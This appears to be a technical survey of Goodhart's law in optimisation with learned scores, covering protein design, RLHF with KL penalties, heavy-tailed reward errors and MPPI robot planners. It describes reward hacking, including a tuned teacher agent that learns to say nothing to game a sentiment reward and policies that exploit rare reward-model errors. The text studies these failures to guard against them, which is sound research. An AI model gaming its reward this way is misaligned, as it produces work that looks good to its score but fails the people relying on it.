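A prior usually describes which possibilities are plausible, but in CbAS it mainly marks where the likelihood can be trusted. Brookes and colleagues mention both readings and choose the second by fitting the prior to the predictor's training sequences. The two readings differ for a natural protein from a distant family, which is realistic but unlike anything in the predictor's training data. The prior also lowers the weight of any excellent sequence far from the data, and Brookes and colleagues acknowledge that a prior can misdirect the search.

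### Refitting the predictor as the search moves

In *Autofocused oracles for model-based design*, Fannjiang and Listgarten (2020) tried to correct the likelihood itself. Their method, *autofocusing*, refits the predictor after each round of the search, using the same measurements but weighting each one by q(x)/p(x), where p is now the distribution of the training data. The predictor then fits best in the region currently being searched, but fits worse elsewhere. This helps only if the predictor is misspecified, since reweighting would not improve a predictor that was right everywhere.

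In the three-region example, 5,000 training sequences drawn from the prior would include about five from the far region. These five could have little effect on an ordinary fit. With a threshold of 4, autofocusing would give them about three quarters of the total weight, and their failure to fold would lower the prediction for the far region. If the training data included no far sequences, reweighting could not correct the prediction there.

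Fannjiang and Listgarten tested autofocusing on the design of superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below a critical temperature. The aim was to make that temperature as high as possible. As before, a model fitted to the full data set of 21,263 materials served as the ground truth, and the predictor learned from simulated data resembling the lower 80%. The table shows results for three of the six search methods, before and after autofocusing. The first two columns of figures cover the 20% of designs with the highest predictions.

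| | Median true temperature (K) | Chance of beating the best training example | Prediction error (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CbAS | 51.5 → 76.4 | 0.11% → 3.78% | 17.2 → 12.9 |
| DbAS (no prior) | 57.0 → 78.9 | 0.11% → 4.4% | 29.6 → 24.5 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 43.4 → 71.4 | 0.05% → 1.60% | 7.4 → 12.7 |

All six methods found better materials with autofocusing. The prior mattered less than in the protein test. CbAS had smaller prediction errors than DbAS and its best material was better, but its median was lower. For reward-weighted regression, the prediction error grew even as the designs improved, probably because the refitted predictor led the search further from the data.

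The main weakness is that a few heavily weighted data points can dominate the refit. If every design either clearly meets the target or clearly misses it, the effective number of data points is the actual number times the prior probability of the target. If one material in a thousand meets the target, 17,015 data points count as about 17. Fannjiang and Listgarten therefore flattened the weights by raising them to the power 0.2. The chance of improvement for CbAS was 3.78% with flattening and 2.29% without it.

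They also define an *oracle gap*, the average difference between the predicted and true chance of success across the current designs. They know of no way to estimate this gap, though a small one would show that the predictions are safe to use. In one-dimensional tests, autofocusing gave little benefit when the data barely reached the best region or already covered it.

### Deciding how far to go

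In these papers, both methods were tested only in simulation. In *Safe model based optimization balancing exploration and reliability for protein sequence design*, Takizawa, Mori and colleagues (2025) studied the problem with laboratory experiments. They trained a predictor of how strongly an antibody binds to its target and compared two searches. One maximised the predicted binding. The other maximised 0.15 times the predicted binding minus the predictor's standard deviation, a pessimistic score that favours sequences near the training data.

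The team made the top 48 antibodies from each search. Cells produced so little of the antibodies from plain maximisation that the team could not measure their binding. Cells produced almost all 48 from the search with the penalty, and five bound more strongly than anything in the training data. The predictor was trained only on binding data, so the proxy left out whether cells could make an antibody, and plain maximisation failed on that property. The penalty helped because cells can usually make antibodies that are close to known ones. Takizawa and colleagues caution that they tested only two tasks and made only a preliminary comparison with CbAS. In their other task, a simulated fluorescence test, the top designs from the two searches did not differ significantly in brightness.

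An uncertainty penalty cannot distinguish viable unfamiliar sequences from unviable ones. *Uncertainty Aware Quality-Diversity Optimization For Offline Biological Sequence Design* (2026) makes this point and combines an ensemble of predictors with a prior from a foundation model, a large model trained on many unlabelled biological sequences. Hunter Elliott and colleagues (2025) describe a similar soft constraint from a protein language model for antibody design. These priors come from much broader data than the predictor's training set, so they can be used to identify realistic sequences, but the ensemble is still needed to identify where the predictor is unreliable.

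Another approach is to improve the predictor's accuracy on unfamiliar proteins. *Constraint-Aware Optimization for Robust Protein Stability Prediction* (2026) raised the rank correlation between predicted and measured stability from 0.486 to 0.540 in one test on such proteins, but slightly reduced accuracy on familiar data. Even the improved predictor makes many errors that a search can exploit.

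The designer still has to choose how far to move from the data, as do developers who tune language models with a KL penalty. Fannjiang and Park (2025), in *Reliable Algorithm Selection for Machine Learning-Guided Design*, studied this choice for the protein GB1, using a data set of measured binding for all 160,000 variants at four positions. Their designs approximately follow a distribution proportional to exp(prediction / T), which is the posterior in inference-based control with a uniform prior. They considered 101 values of the temperature T and asked which would give designs whose average binding reached a chosen target.

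For most targets, someone who trusted the predictions picked at least one failing temperature in every trial. Calibrating the predictions on held-out data did no better, which supports Demski's doubt that calibration protects against extreme values. Unlike the designs, the held-out data resembled the training data.

Fannjiang and Park instead estimate the predictor's average error on the designs and subtract it. They take 5,000 held-out measurements and weight each by how much more often the design method would produce that sequence. This kept the error rate below their limit of 10% for every target, although their method more often selected nothing when the target was ambitious.

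The guarantee requires the exact weights, which are available for GB1 because the designer sets the probability of each amino acid directly. Fannjiang and Park had to estimate the weights in a second test, which compared 78 design set-ups for RNA molecules, some of which used CbAS. The error rate exceeded 10% but was still far below the rate from trusting the predictions, and the choices that failed came close to the target. *ConfHit* (2026), which gives guarantees for generated molecules, also has to estimate such weights, and uses only four numbers per molecule to keep the estimates stable.

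*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) limits the departure from the prior directly. The designer starts with a safe source of sequences and chooses a tolerable rate of failures, such as sequences that cells cannot express. The method then uses data from the safe source to cap how many times as often any sequence may appear in the new designs as in the safe source. In the three-region example, a cap of 50 would hold the far region to at most 5% of the designs, instead of 75.5%.

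Prinster and colleagues prove that the average failure rate stays within the stated tolerance, even with limited data, as long as the environment does not change. In their sequence-design experiments, a moderate limit even improved the results, because the search evaluated fewer infeasible sequences. The cap controls only the failures that the designer has defined and recorded in the safe data. It does not correct the predictor's ranking of the remaining sequences.

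## Tuning language models with a reward and a KL penalty

Developers who tune a language model must decide, as protein designers do, how far to let the outputs move from the data used to learn the score. In RLHF, the score comes from the reward model, and tuning starts from a language model called the *base policy*. Training maximizes the average reward minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the tuned model and the base policy.

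### The penalty as a prior

If training maximised the reward alone, the optimal model would produce the single highest-scoring text every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward. Milder forms, with repetitive and less fluent text, have appeared in translation, summarisation and dialogue systems.

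The penalty prevents collapse, and it also turns the training objective into Bayesian inference. Write p(x) for the probability of a text x under the base policy, q(x) for its probability under the tuned model, r(x) for its reward and T for the size of the penalty. Training maximises

J(q) = E_q[r(x)] − T × KL(q‖p), with KL(q‖p) = E_q[log(q(x)/p(x))]

where E_q is the average over texts from the tuned model. The posterior with the base policy as prior is

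p\*(x) = p(x) × exp(r(x)/T) / Z

where the *normalising constant* Z is the average of exp(r(x)/T) under the base policy. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(x) = T log Z + T log(p\*(x)/p(x)). When this replaces r(x) in the objective, p(x) cancels and leaves

J(q) = T log Z − T × KL(q‖p\*)

Z does not depend on q, so the objective is highest when KL(q‖p\*) is zero, which happens when the tuned model q equals the posterior p\*. The penalty coefficient is the temperature.

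A real network can only approximate p\*. Training adjusts its weights to make KL(q‖p\*) small, which statisticians call variational inference. A developer can also approximate a posterior without training, for example by sampling from the base policy and discarding unacceptable texts. Korbak and colleagues value this view because it separates the error of choosing a posterior that describes the wrong behaviour from the error of approximating that posterior poorly. These errors can offset each other. For example, when the posterior favours a bad response that the base policy almost never produces, the network will not learn to give that response if it is never sampled during training.

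They also argue that the divergence matters more than the reward maximisation. Maximising reward without it leads to collapse, while a method that is not equivalent to reinforcement learning and minimises a slightly different divergence works about as well as RLHF. They concede that their account does not yet explain why average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF. A normally distributed reward would produce this pattern. If its standard deviation under the base policy is s, the posterior raises the mean by s²/T and has a KL divergence of s²/(2T²) from the base policy, so the gain is s × √(2 KL).

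### How the true reward rises and then falls

The standard measurements of Goodhart's law in RLHF come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels were too expensive for the number of runs they wanted, so they replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train and validate smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies, using either reinforcement learning or *best-of-n*, which samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

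With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold reward followed

- best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model and the method. Both curves rise and then fall. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so their curves fell more slowly. The team chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

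Gao and colleagues relate the curves to the four kinds of Goodhart failure. Regressional failure from normally distributed noise makes the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy but cannot make it fall, so it cannot explain the peak on its own. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to score ever longer answers higher. A causal failure would look much like a regressional one in these curves, and they thought the models of 2022 were too weak for adversarial strategies.

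Most of their reinforcement-learning runs had no KL penalty. Adding one did not measurably improve the gold reward at a given distance from the base policy. It only made training stop earlier on the same curve, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. The result fits the Bayesian reading, in which the temperature determines how far the posterior moves from the prior but does not correct errors in the likelihood.

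### Light and heavy tails

The damage from those errors depends on how often very large ones occur. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the proxy reward as the true value plus an error, and ask what happens when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of larger errors falls more slowly than any exponential.

In a simple light-tailed case, the value v and the error are independent standard normals under the base policy. The posterior multiplies the density of v by exp(v/T), and completing the square in −v²/2 + v/T gives a normal distribution with mean 1/T. The same happens to the error. Each shift adds 1/(2T²) nats of KL divergence, for a total of 1/T². At temperature 0.5, the expected value is 2, the expected proxy reward is 4 and the KL divergence is 4 nats. Half of the gain in proxy reward is error, which is ordinary regressional Goodhart,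 but lowering the temperature still raises the expected value. Kwa and colleagues generalise this: if value and error are independent and light-tailed, and the value has no upper limit, the expected value grows without limit as the penalty shrinks.

Now suppose that the error exceeds t with probability 1/t², for any t above 1. An error above 1,000 then has a probability of one in a million. A tuned model that raises this probability to 1%, and changes nothing else, has a KL divergence from the base policy of

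0.01 × log(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 × log(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.08 nats

This adds about 20 to the expected proxy reward, since 1% of responses now have an error above 1,000, and such errors average 2,000 in this distribution. If the error is independent of the true value, the true value does not change. With normal errors, the same gain would require a KL divergence of 100 nats, and half of that gain would be in true value.

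The general theorem covers any heavy-tailed proxy reward with a finite mean. For any KL budget, however small, and any target reward, some tuned model stays within the budget and has an expected proxy reward above the target. If the true value is light-tailed, its average under these models must return to the base policy's level, or below, as the budget shrinks to zero. The team calls this *catastrophic Goodhart*. The theorem proves that such models exist, but whether training finds one depends on the details of the run.

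In this case the posterior does not exist. Its normalising constant is the average of exp(error/T), which is infinite at every temperature because the exponential grows faster than the 1/t² tail shrinks. In terms of inference, an error that would mislead a maximiser becomes a likelihood that no prior with such a tail can normalise.

A real language model has a finite number of possible outputs, so its rewards have a maximum and the posterior exists, but extreme errors can still dominate it. Suppose one response in a million has an error of 1,000 and the rest have none. At temperature 50, the faulty responses make up 99.8% of the posterior. At temperature 100, their share falls to about 2%, but a response that is truly better by one point gains only 1% in weight. A penalty strong enough to suppress the extreme errors also suppresses most of the useful signal in the reward.

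Kwa and colleagues also study an optimiser that replaces the exponential with a threshold, accepting only responses whose proxy reward exceeds it. If the error is independent of the value and its tail is sufficiently heavier than the value's, the expected value still falls back to the base policy's average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail instead falls faster than any exponential, the expected value grows without limit, provided that the value has no upper bound.

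The favourable results all require the goal and error to be independent, an assumption the team thinks real reward models violate. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption. When goal and error are jointly normal and the goal has the larger variance, selecting for the proxy still raises the goal without limit. When the error has the larger variance, the goal can fall, even though both tails are light. For example, if the goal has variance 1, the error has variance 4 and their covariance is −1.5, the posterior's expected goal value is (1 − 1.5)/T, which falls as optimisation gets stronger.

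Their heavy-tailed example gives the largest errors to the options with the lowest goal values. When the chance of an error above t is 1/t², options with a proxy score above 100 have an average goal value of about 0.0001, compared with 1 before selection. A heavier tail is not always more harmful. With a lighter tail of 1/t³, the average is even lower, about 0.000001, because a very large error is then even stronger evidence of a poor option.

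A high correlation between proxy and goal is only weak evidence that strong selection on the proxy is safe. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives a rule of thumb for errors with a power-law tail. The fraction of options selected should be no smaller than the ratio of the error's standard deviation to the goal's. By this rule, a correlation of 0.99 justifies selecting the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. For normal errors, the paper's corresponding estimate allows selection down to about one option in 50 billion at a correlation of 0.99.

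To see which case applies to actual reward models, Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha with 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed. So did the smaller model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens, while Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. Samples of this size would usually miss a one-in-a-million error, so the team also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. The best response they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses. A model that gave this response 1% of the time would gain 0.019 in expected reward and add 13 nats of KL divergence, which is the opposite of catastrophic Goodhart.

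The team examined only these two models and searched only a tiny part of the possible inputs. It also measured the whole reward, and a light-tailed reward suggests light-tailed errors but doesn't prove them.

### A base policy that imitates people

So far we have assumed that the base policy is a prior the developer trusts. In practice it is a learned imitation of human writing. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that keeping a model close to an imitation does not keep it close to the people imitated.

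Suppose the people would never take some action and the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. The imitator is still very accurate by the usual standard, since the KL divergence from the people to the imitator is only 0.01 nats. But a tuned model can take that action every time with a KL divergence of log(100), or 4.6 nats, from the imitator, even though its divergence from the people is infinite.

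Better Bayesian reasoning does not close this gap. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal imitator whose prior covers every computable hypothesis about how people behave, with weight 2^(−L) for a program L bits long. For each hypothesis, there is another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts actions that earn nearly the maximum reward. If specifying this change takes 100 extra bits, the second hypothesis has about 2^(−100) of the first one's weight. Data from before the event cannot change this ratio, because both hypotheses predict it equally well. Once the event occurs, the tuned model can behave as the second hypothesis predicts for the rest of its existence, with a total KL divergence from the imitator of only about 100 × log 2, or 69 nats.

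More training data helps only by making unprecedented events harder to describe, and the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows extremely slowly. The argument also doesn't depend on how careful the people being imitated were. Realizability holds throughout, since one of the imitator's hypotheses describes them correctly. The imitator's guarantee covers predictions of what people do, but the optimiser searches for things they would not do that the imitator has failed to rule out.

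Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model. In a conversation between a teacher and a student, the base model wrote the student's replies, and an agent that started from the same model learned to write the teacher's part. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive the reply sounded. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens, and a hard limit kept the agent's total KL divergence from the base model to 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

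With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. An empty reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and it is so short that many fit into one conversation. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. With 10 nats, it said nothing only part of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo rated the untuned teacher better than the 20-nat agent in 89% of comparisons and the 10-nat agent in 85%.

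Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies, because once a conversation has gone silent, the base model also predicts more silence. In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, empty replies were at least as frequent. Limiting the divergence per token would therefore not address the problem. A budget of 10 nats allows a model to adopt behaviour that the base policy shows about once in 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would stay silent like this. They acknowledge that the experiment does not test one step in their argument, the claim that near-optimal behaviour is simple because it is optimal.

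Changing the distance measure does not solve this. They show that if the designer instead limits total variation distance (the summed differences in probability), only reward-maximising actions become more likely, even when the base policy is the trusted people themselves. They propose changing the prior, using a *pessimistic imitator* that keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses and gives each action the lowest probability any of them assigns.

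For example, suppose three hypotheses remain, and they put the chance that a person would delete a file at 0%, 2% and 10%. An ordinary Bayesian averages these figures, but the pessimistic imitator uses the lowest, 0%. It also uses the lowest figure for keeping the file, which is 90%. These two probabilities add up to 90%, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining 10% probability. If the true hypothesis is in the set, the imitator never assigns an action a higher probability than the true one, so any KL limit relative to the imitator also holds relative to people.

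In theory, that removes the failure if the set of hypotheses includes the truth (realizability). But nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a large model. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse a small ensemble as a substitute where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses. The method would also prevent useful behaviour that no person would show.

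### A base policy that is too sure

A prior can also rule out too much. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu et al., 2022) studies simulated robots that start from recordings of an expert. A neural network learns to predict a normal distribution over the expert's action in each state. The spread is reasonable near the recorded states but collapses almost to zero away from them, so the predictions are most confident where the network has no data.

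The KL penalty between two normal distributions includes the squared difference between their means divided by twice the prior's variance. If the tuned mean action differs from the prior's by 0.5, this term is 0.125 nats when the prior's standard deviation is 1, and 1,250 nats when it is 0.01. With such a small standard deviation, the penalty pulls the robot towards the prior's poor predictions in unfamiliar states and makes training unstable. Rudner and colleagues replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows away from its data, and the robots learned much better.

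Their remedy, a Gaussian process, conflicts with the pessimistic imitator. A Gaussian process allows many actions in an unfamiliar state, which lets the robot learn there, but an optimiser can exploit that freedom. The pessimistic imitator would stop and ask for help. In unfamiliar states, a prior meant to speed up learning therefore needs to behave in the opposite way to one meant to prevent harm.

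### Penalties that count rare events more

For heavy tails, the obvious response is a penalty that charges more for large increases in the probability of rare outputs. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose the Rényi divergence

D_a(q‖p) = log E_q[(q(x)/p(x))^(a − 1)] / (a − 1)

where the *order* a is a number above 1. As a approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. At higher orders, outputs whose probability has grown by a large factor dominate the average.

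The table applies it to the error that exceeds t with probability 1/t². Each row describes a change that raises the expected proxy reward by about 20, and the last three columns give the KL divergence of that change in nats.

| Size of error | Base probability | Tuned probability | KL | Rényi, order 2 | Rényi, order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1% | 0.082 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
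| Above 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.1% | 0.011 | 4.6 | 8.1 |
| Above 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.01% | 0.001 | 4.6 | 9.2 |

The KL penalty for the same gain shrinks as the errors get larger and rarer, whereas a penalty of order 3 grows. Order 2 is the borderline for this tail. A model can still gain without limit at order 2 by spreading the extra probability over many sizes of error, because the error has infinite variance.

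Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected proxy reward is bounded for a fixed budget. Their theorem covers tails that are heavier than exponential but lighter than any power of t, so it does not apply to the table's example. The best policy under a Rényi limit drops every response below some reward threshold and weights the rest by a power of their distance above it, whereas the KL posterior uses an exponential. At order 2, a response ten times as far above the threshold gets ten times the weight.

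They tested Rényi divergence penalties of orders 1 (the KL penalty) to 10 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using a small reward model for training and a stronger one as the gold standard. To create heavy tails, they raised the size of each training reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, which preserves the ranking of responses. With the KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then collapsed. With orders of 2 and above, it usually rose and levelled off. Some of this stability may come from a stronger penalty, because they used the same penalty coefficient throughout and the Rényi divergence never decreases as the order increases. The theorem limits how far the proxy reward can grow but does not guarantee any true value.

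### Adjusting the optimisation at the time of use

Other methods leave the language model unchanged and control how they select among its sampled responses. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) chooses between an exponential weighting, which corresponds to the KL penalty, and a more cautious linear weighting, which corresponds to a chi-squared penalty, a relative of the Rényi divergence of order 2. With rewards scaled between 0 and 1 and a temperature of 0.1, the exponential weighting gives a response with reward 1 a weight 148 times that of a response with reward 0.5. The ratio is 1.8 under the linear weighting and 2.9 at a setting halfway between the two.

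The method chooses a setting for each prompt based on the distribution of the highest scores. The rewards have a maximum, so "heavy tail" has a different meaning here. It describes a prompt for which many responses score close to that maximum. The method is cautious on such prompts and aggressive on those where high scores are very rare.

Hsu and colleagues tested the adaptive method on mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and human-preference data, with up to 1,024 responses per prompt. As the number of responses grew, the exponential weighting and plain best-of-n typically lost accuracy after an initial gain, while the linear weighting stopped improving early. The adaptive method reached a higher peak than the linear weighting and avoided the later decline. Its estimate of the tail is noisy with fewer than about 50 responses. It also uses only the reward model's scores, so it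 cannot detect whether the highest ones are mistakes.

Finding how strongly to select for the proxy reward requires some true rewards. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that for best-of-n and similar methods, the expected true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. A developer who has both proxy and true scores for a sample of responses can therefore use their algorithm, HedgeTune, to search for the peak and stop there.

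They also show how to approximate the KL posterior without training. Their method, *Best-of-Poisson*, draws a number from a Poisson distribution, adds one, samples that many responses from the base policy, and keeps the one with the highest score. If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the resulting policy's KL divergence from the base policy is within 0.007 nats of the exact posterior's at the same average reward.

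A developer can always spread scores evenly by replacing each one with its rank, and the posterior then exists however extreme the original scores were. But ranking does not correct the errors. With the 1/t² error and an independent, normally distributed value, the top one-millionth of responses by rank have errors above about 1,000 and an average value close to zero. Khalaf and colleagues would find the peak before that point, but they could not raise it without a better reward.

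### Labelling the outputs that tuning will produce

Improving the reward requires new labels, which developers often collect on the tuned model's outputs, retraining the reward model in rounds. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve for reinforcement learning which implies, under simplifying assumptions, that covering a distance d in k rounds rather than one adds β × d × log k to the gold reward. This gain comes entirely from the β term, so repeated labelling would leave the regressional part of the failure unchanged.

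Each round costs time and money. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) ask which outputs a developer should label before a single round of tuning. They correct a cheap automated judge with a limited number of expert labels. Labels on the base policy's outputs rarely cover the outputs that matter, just as autofocusing cannot correct a protein predictor in a region without measurements.

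They prove that the loss from tuning on the corrected judge is at most

coverage × variance of the remaining error / (2T)

Coverage is the largest factor by which any plausible tuned model could over-represent an output relative to the sample that experts label. To minimise it, the developer finds the highest probability that any plausible tuned model would give each output, then rescales these probabilities into a distribution to sample from. The team calls this *envelope sampling*. In practice, the developer can tune a model on the uncorrected judge, sample from it, and keep its rarer outputs more often.

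In a simple model, envelope sampling needs far fewer labels than sampling from the base policy. Suppose there are 1,000 bad outputs, which the base policy produces 0.1% of the time in total. The judge prefers all of them to the good output, and each label corrects the judge only on the labeled output. By the team's formulas, if the judge's preference for bad outputs is 15 times the temperature, then even with 1.8 million labels on base-policy outputs, there is a 95% probability that at least 97% of the tuned model's outputs will be bad. With envelope sampling, 20,000 labels are enough to find all 1,000 bad outputs with 95% probability, provided that the developer has allowed for large enough errors in the judge.

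In experiments on clinical notes and in a controlled test of sycophancy, correcting the judge with envelope samples reduced reward hacking, but correcting it with base-policy samples did not. The method assumes that the judge's distance from the true reward is within a limit set by the developer, and Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption typically cannot be verified.

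## A robot planner that weights sampled plans by a learned reward

Developers usually finish tuning a language model before anyone uses it. A robot that plans by inference computes a new posterior over its actions many times a second, each time from wherever its last action left it. The most widely used method of this kind, according to Honda, is *model predictive path integral control* (MPPI). Each cycle has four steps:

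1. Draw action sequences from the prior, usually by adding random noise to the previous plan.
2. Simulate each sequence and add up its reward.
3. Give each sequence a weight proportional to exp(reward / T), where T is the temperature, and rescale the weights to add up to one.
4. Average the sequences using these weights, execute the first action, and keep the rest as the starting point for the next cycle.

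The weights leave out the prior because the prior already determines how often each kind of sequence is sampled. Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017), in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, used the method to drive a one-fifth-scale car around a dirt track. They could simulate 1,200 sequences on a graphics processor, each 2.5 seconds long, 40 times a second.

MPPI can use any reward that a computer can evaluate, including one learned from people. According to *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), robots that learn a reward from demonstrations tend to pass it to a separate online planner such as MPPI.

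### Four sampled plans

Suppose a planner samples four plans, A to D, for a robot arm that has to open a drawer. The learned reward matches the true reward for A, B and C. Plan D moves the hand into a corner that the training data never covered, and its learned reward is 4 although its true reward is 0.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Plan D | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | |
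| Learned reward | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | |
| Weight at temperature 5 | 18.1% | 22.1% | 27.0% | 32.9% | 3.8 |
| Weight at temperature 0.5 | 0.2% | 1.6% | 11.7% | 86.5% | 1.3 |

With equal weights, the average true reward is 1.5 and the average learned reward is 2.5. At temperature 5, the average true reward falls to 1.43 and the average learned reward rises to 2.75. At temperature 0.5, they are 0.39 and 3.84.

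The last column gives the *effective sample size*, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. It is 4 when all four plans count equally and 1 when a single plan has all the weight. A low value shows that the planner is relying on very few plans, whether those plans are good or bad, so it isn't a reliable sign of a bad reward. The value fell to 1.3 as plan D took over, but it would still have been 1.3 if the learned reward had been right about D too. The same four percentages would have appeared in a different order, with plan C at 86.5%.

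*Learning to Bias* (2026), a paper on a related sampling method, likewise warns that effective sample size does not guarantee accuracy. Yoon and Kim (2026) ran MPPI with 500 samples and an exactly correct cost function in *Finite-Sample Closed-Loop Stability of Model Predictive Path Integral Control*. The system settled as it should, even though the effective sample size averaged only about 0.3% of the samples, or one and a half plans.

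Robotics researchers mostly treat a low effective sample size as a sampling problem. Honda suggests using more samples, or adjusting their number as the effective sample size changes. In *Sampling-based Model Predictive Control as Sequential Monte Carlo Inference*, Garrett, Yan and Kingston (2026) copy promising half-finished plans and drop poor ones whenever the effective sample size falls below a threshold. This cut collisions by 30% in a long-horizon navigation task. In *Inferring Smooth Control*, Watson and Peters (2022) choose the temperature that maximises the estimated reward minus a penalty proportional to 1/√(effective sample size).

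These remedies make sense when the reward is right. Yoon and Kim's system was unstable with 10 or 20 samples, and it settled faster with each increase from 200 to 10,000. When the reward is wrong, extra samples give the planner more chances to find a plan like plan D. Watson and Peters's penalty accounts for the error from having few samples, not the error in the reward.

### What harder search did to true performance

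Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured how much MPPI gains or loses when it plans with a reward learned from human preferences. A person, or a program standing in for one, saw pairs of short recordings and picked the better one. A small neural network then learned a reward for each moment, such that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

where R is the total reward of a recording. A "can't tell" answer counted as a 50% preference.

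The prior came from a *cloned policy*, a network trained to imitate recorded behaviour. At each step, the planner sampled 256 plans of 20 steps each by adding noise to the cloned policy's plan. It simulated them with the true physics, so if it did worse than a planner with the true reward, the learned reward was the only cause.

Two of the tasks were simulated walkers, HalfCheetah and Hopper. Crowd workers labelled 2,000 pairs for these, and their labels agreed with the true ranking on 73% and 64% of pairs, respectively. In the other main tasks, a simulated arm opened a drawer, slid a plate or opened a window. A program supplied noisy labels for these, and the two researchers also labelled some drawer and plate recordings without seeing the true scores. The table gives the average true return. A temperature of 3 gives a gentle search, and 0.01 is close to picking the best-scoring plan.

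| | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 simulated labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 simulated labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy alone | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Equal weights | 233 | 418 | 852 | 852 | 1,051 |
| Learned reward, temperature 3 | 480 | 468 | 707 | 851 | 950 |
| Learned reward, temperature 0.01 | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| True reward, temperature 0.01 | 980 | 396 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |

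With the learned reward, the lower temperature gave a lower return in every column. With human labels, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs at every temperature of 0.1 or below, although the cloned policy opened it every time. Hopper is a special case. Low temperatures hurt there even with the true reward, because the robot tended to fall over after the 20 steps that a plan covered.

Harder search sometimes raised the return. On the window task, the return rose from 295 with equal weights to between 375 and 392, whatever the number of labels. With 2,000 simulated labels instead of 500, harder search also raised the return on the drawer task, from 899 at temperature 3 to 948 at 0.01. On the plate task, it lowered the return from 977 to 319 even with 2,000 labels.

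Bakshi and Bose tested the effect of the number of samples by using best-of-n on noisy copies of the cloned policy's action. A single noisy action had a return of 755 on the drawer and 878 on the plate. With a scorer trained on 500 labels, choosing among 16 or more candidates did clearly worse, with returns of 530 and 375. With 2,000 labels, choosing beat a single noisy action at every n.

The most accurate labels gave the worst results. One researcher's drawer labels matched the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs where the researcher chose a winner, and the reward learned from them predicted held-out labels with 97% accuracy. The problem was the 55 pairs the researcher marked "can't tell". When Bakshi and Bose ranked all 300 pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, and it did equally well after they dropped 55 pairs at random. When they kept only the pairs the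 researcher had decided, it never opened the drawer, even with those pairs ranked by true return. A planner chooses among slight variations on one plan, so it depends on the close comparisons that people find hard.

Standard accuracy checks therefore did not reveal the problem. The drawer reward trained on 500 labels had a held-out accuracy of 88%, but its correlation with the true reward across the planner's samples was only 0.07. That correlation determines whether light search improves the true return. As search gets stronger, the true return on each task roughly follows the curve that Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n. It rose before falling on the walkers, but fell from the start on the drawer and plate.

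### When it is better not to search

Bakshi and Bose prove a limit on the damage at each step. For N sampled plans, they measure how far the weights have moved from equal weights by

s = √(N / effective sample size − 1)

This distance is 0 for equal weights and about 16 when one plan out of 256 has all the weight. The planner's estimated gain is the rise in average learned reward compared with equal weights. It can differ from the true gain only if the errors vary between plans, since an error shared by every plan changes no weights. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the difference is at most σ × s, where σ is the standard deviation of the errors across the plans. So

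guaranteed gain = estimated gain − σ × s

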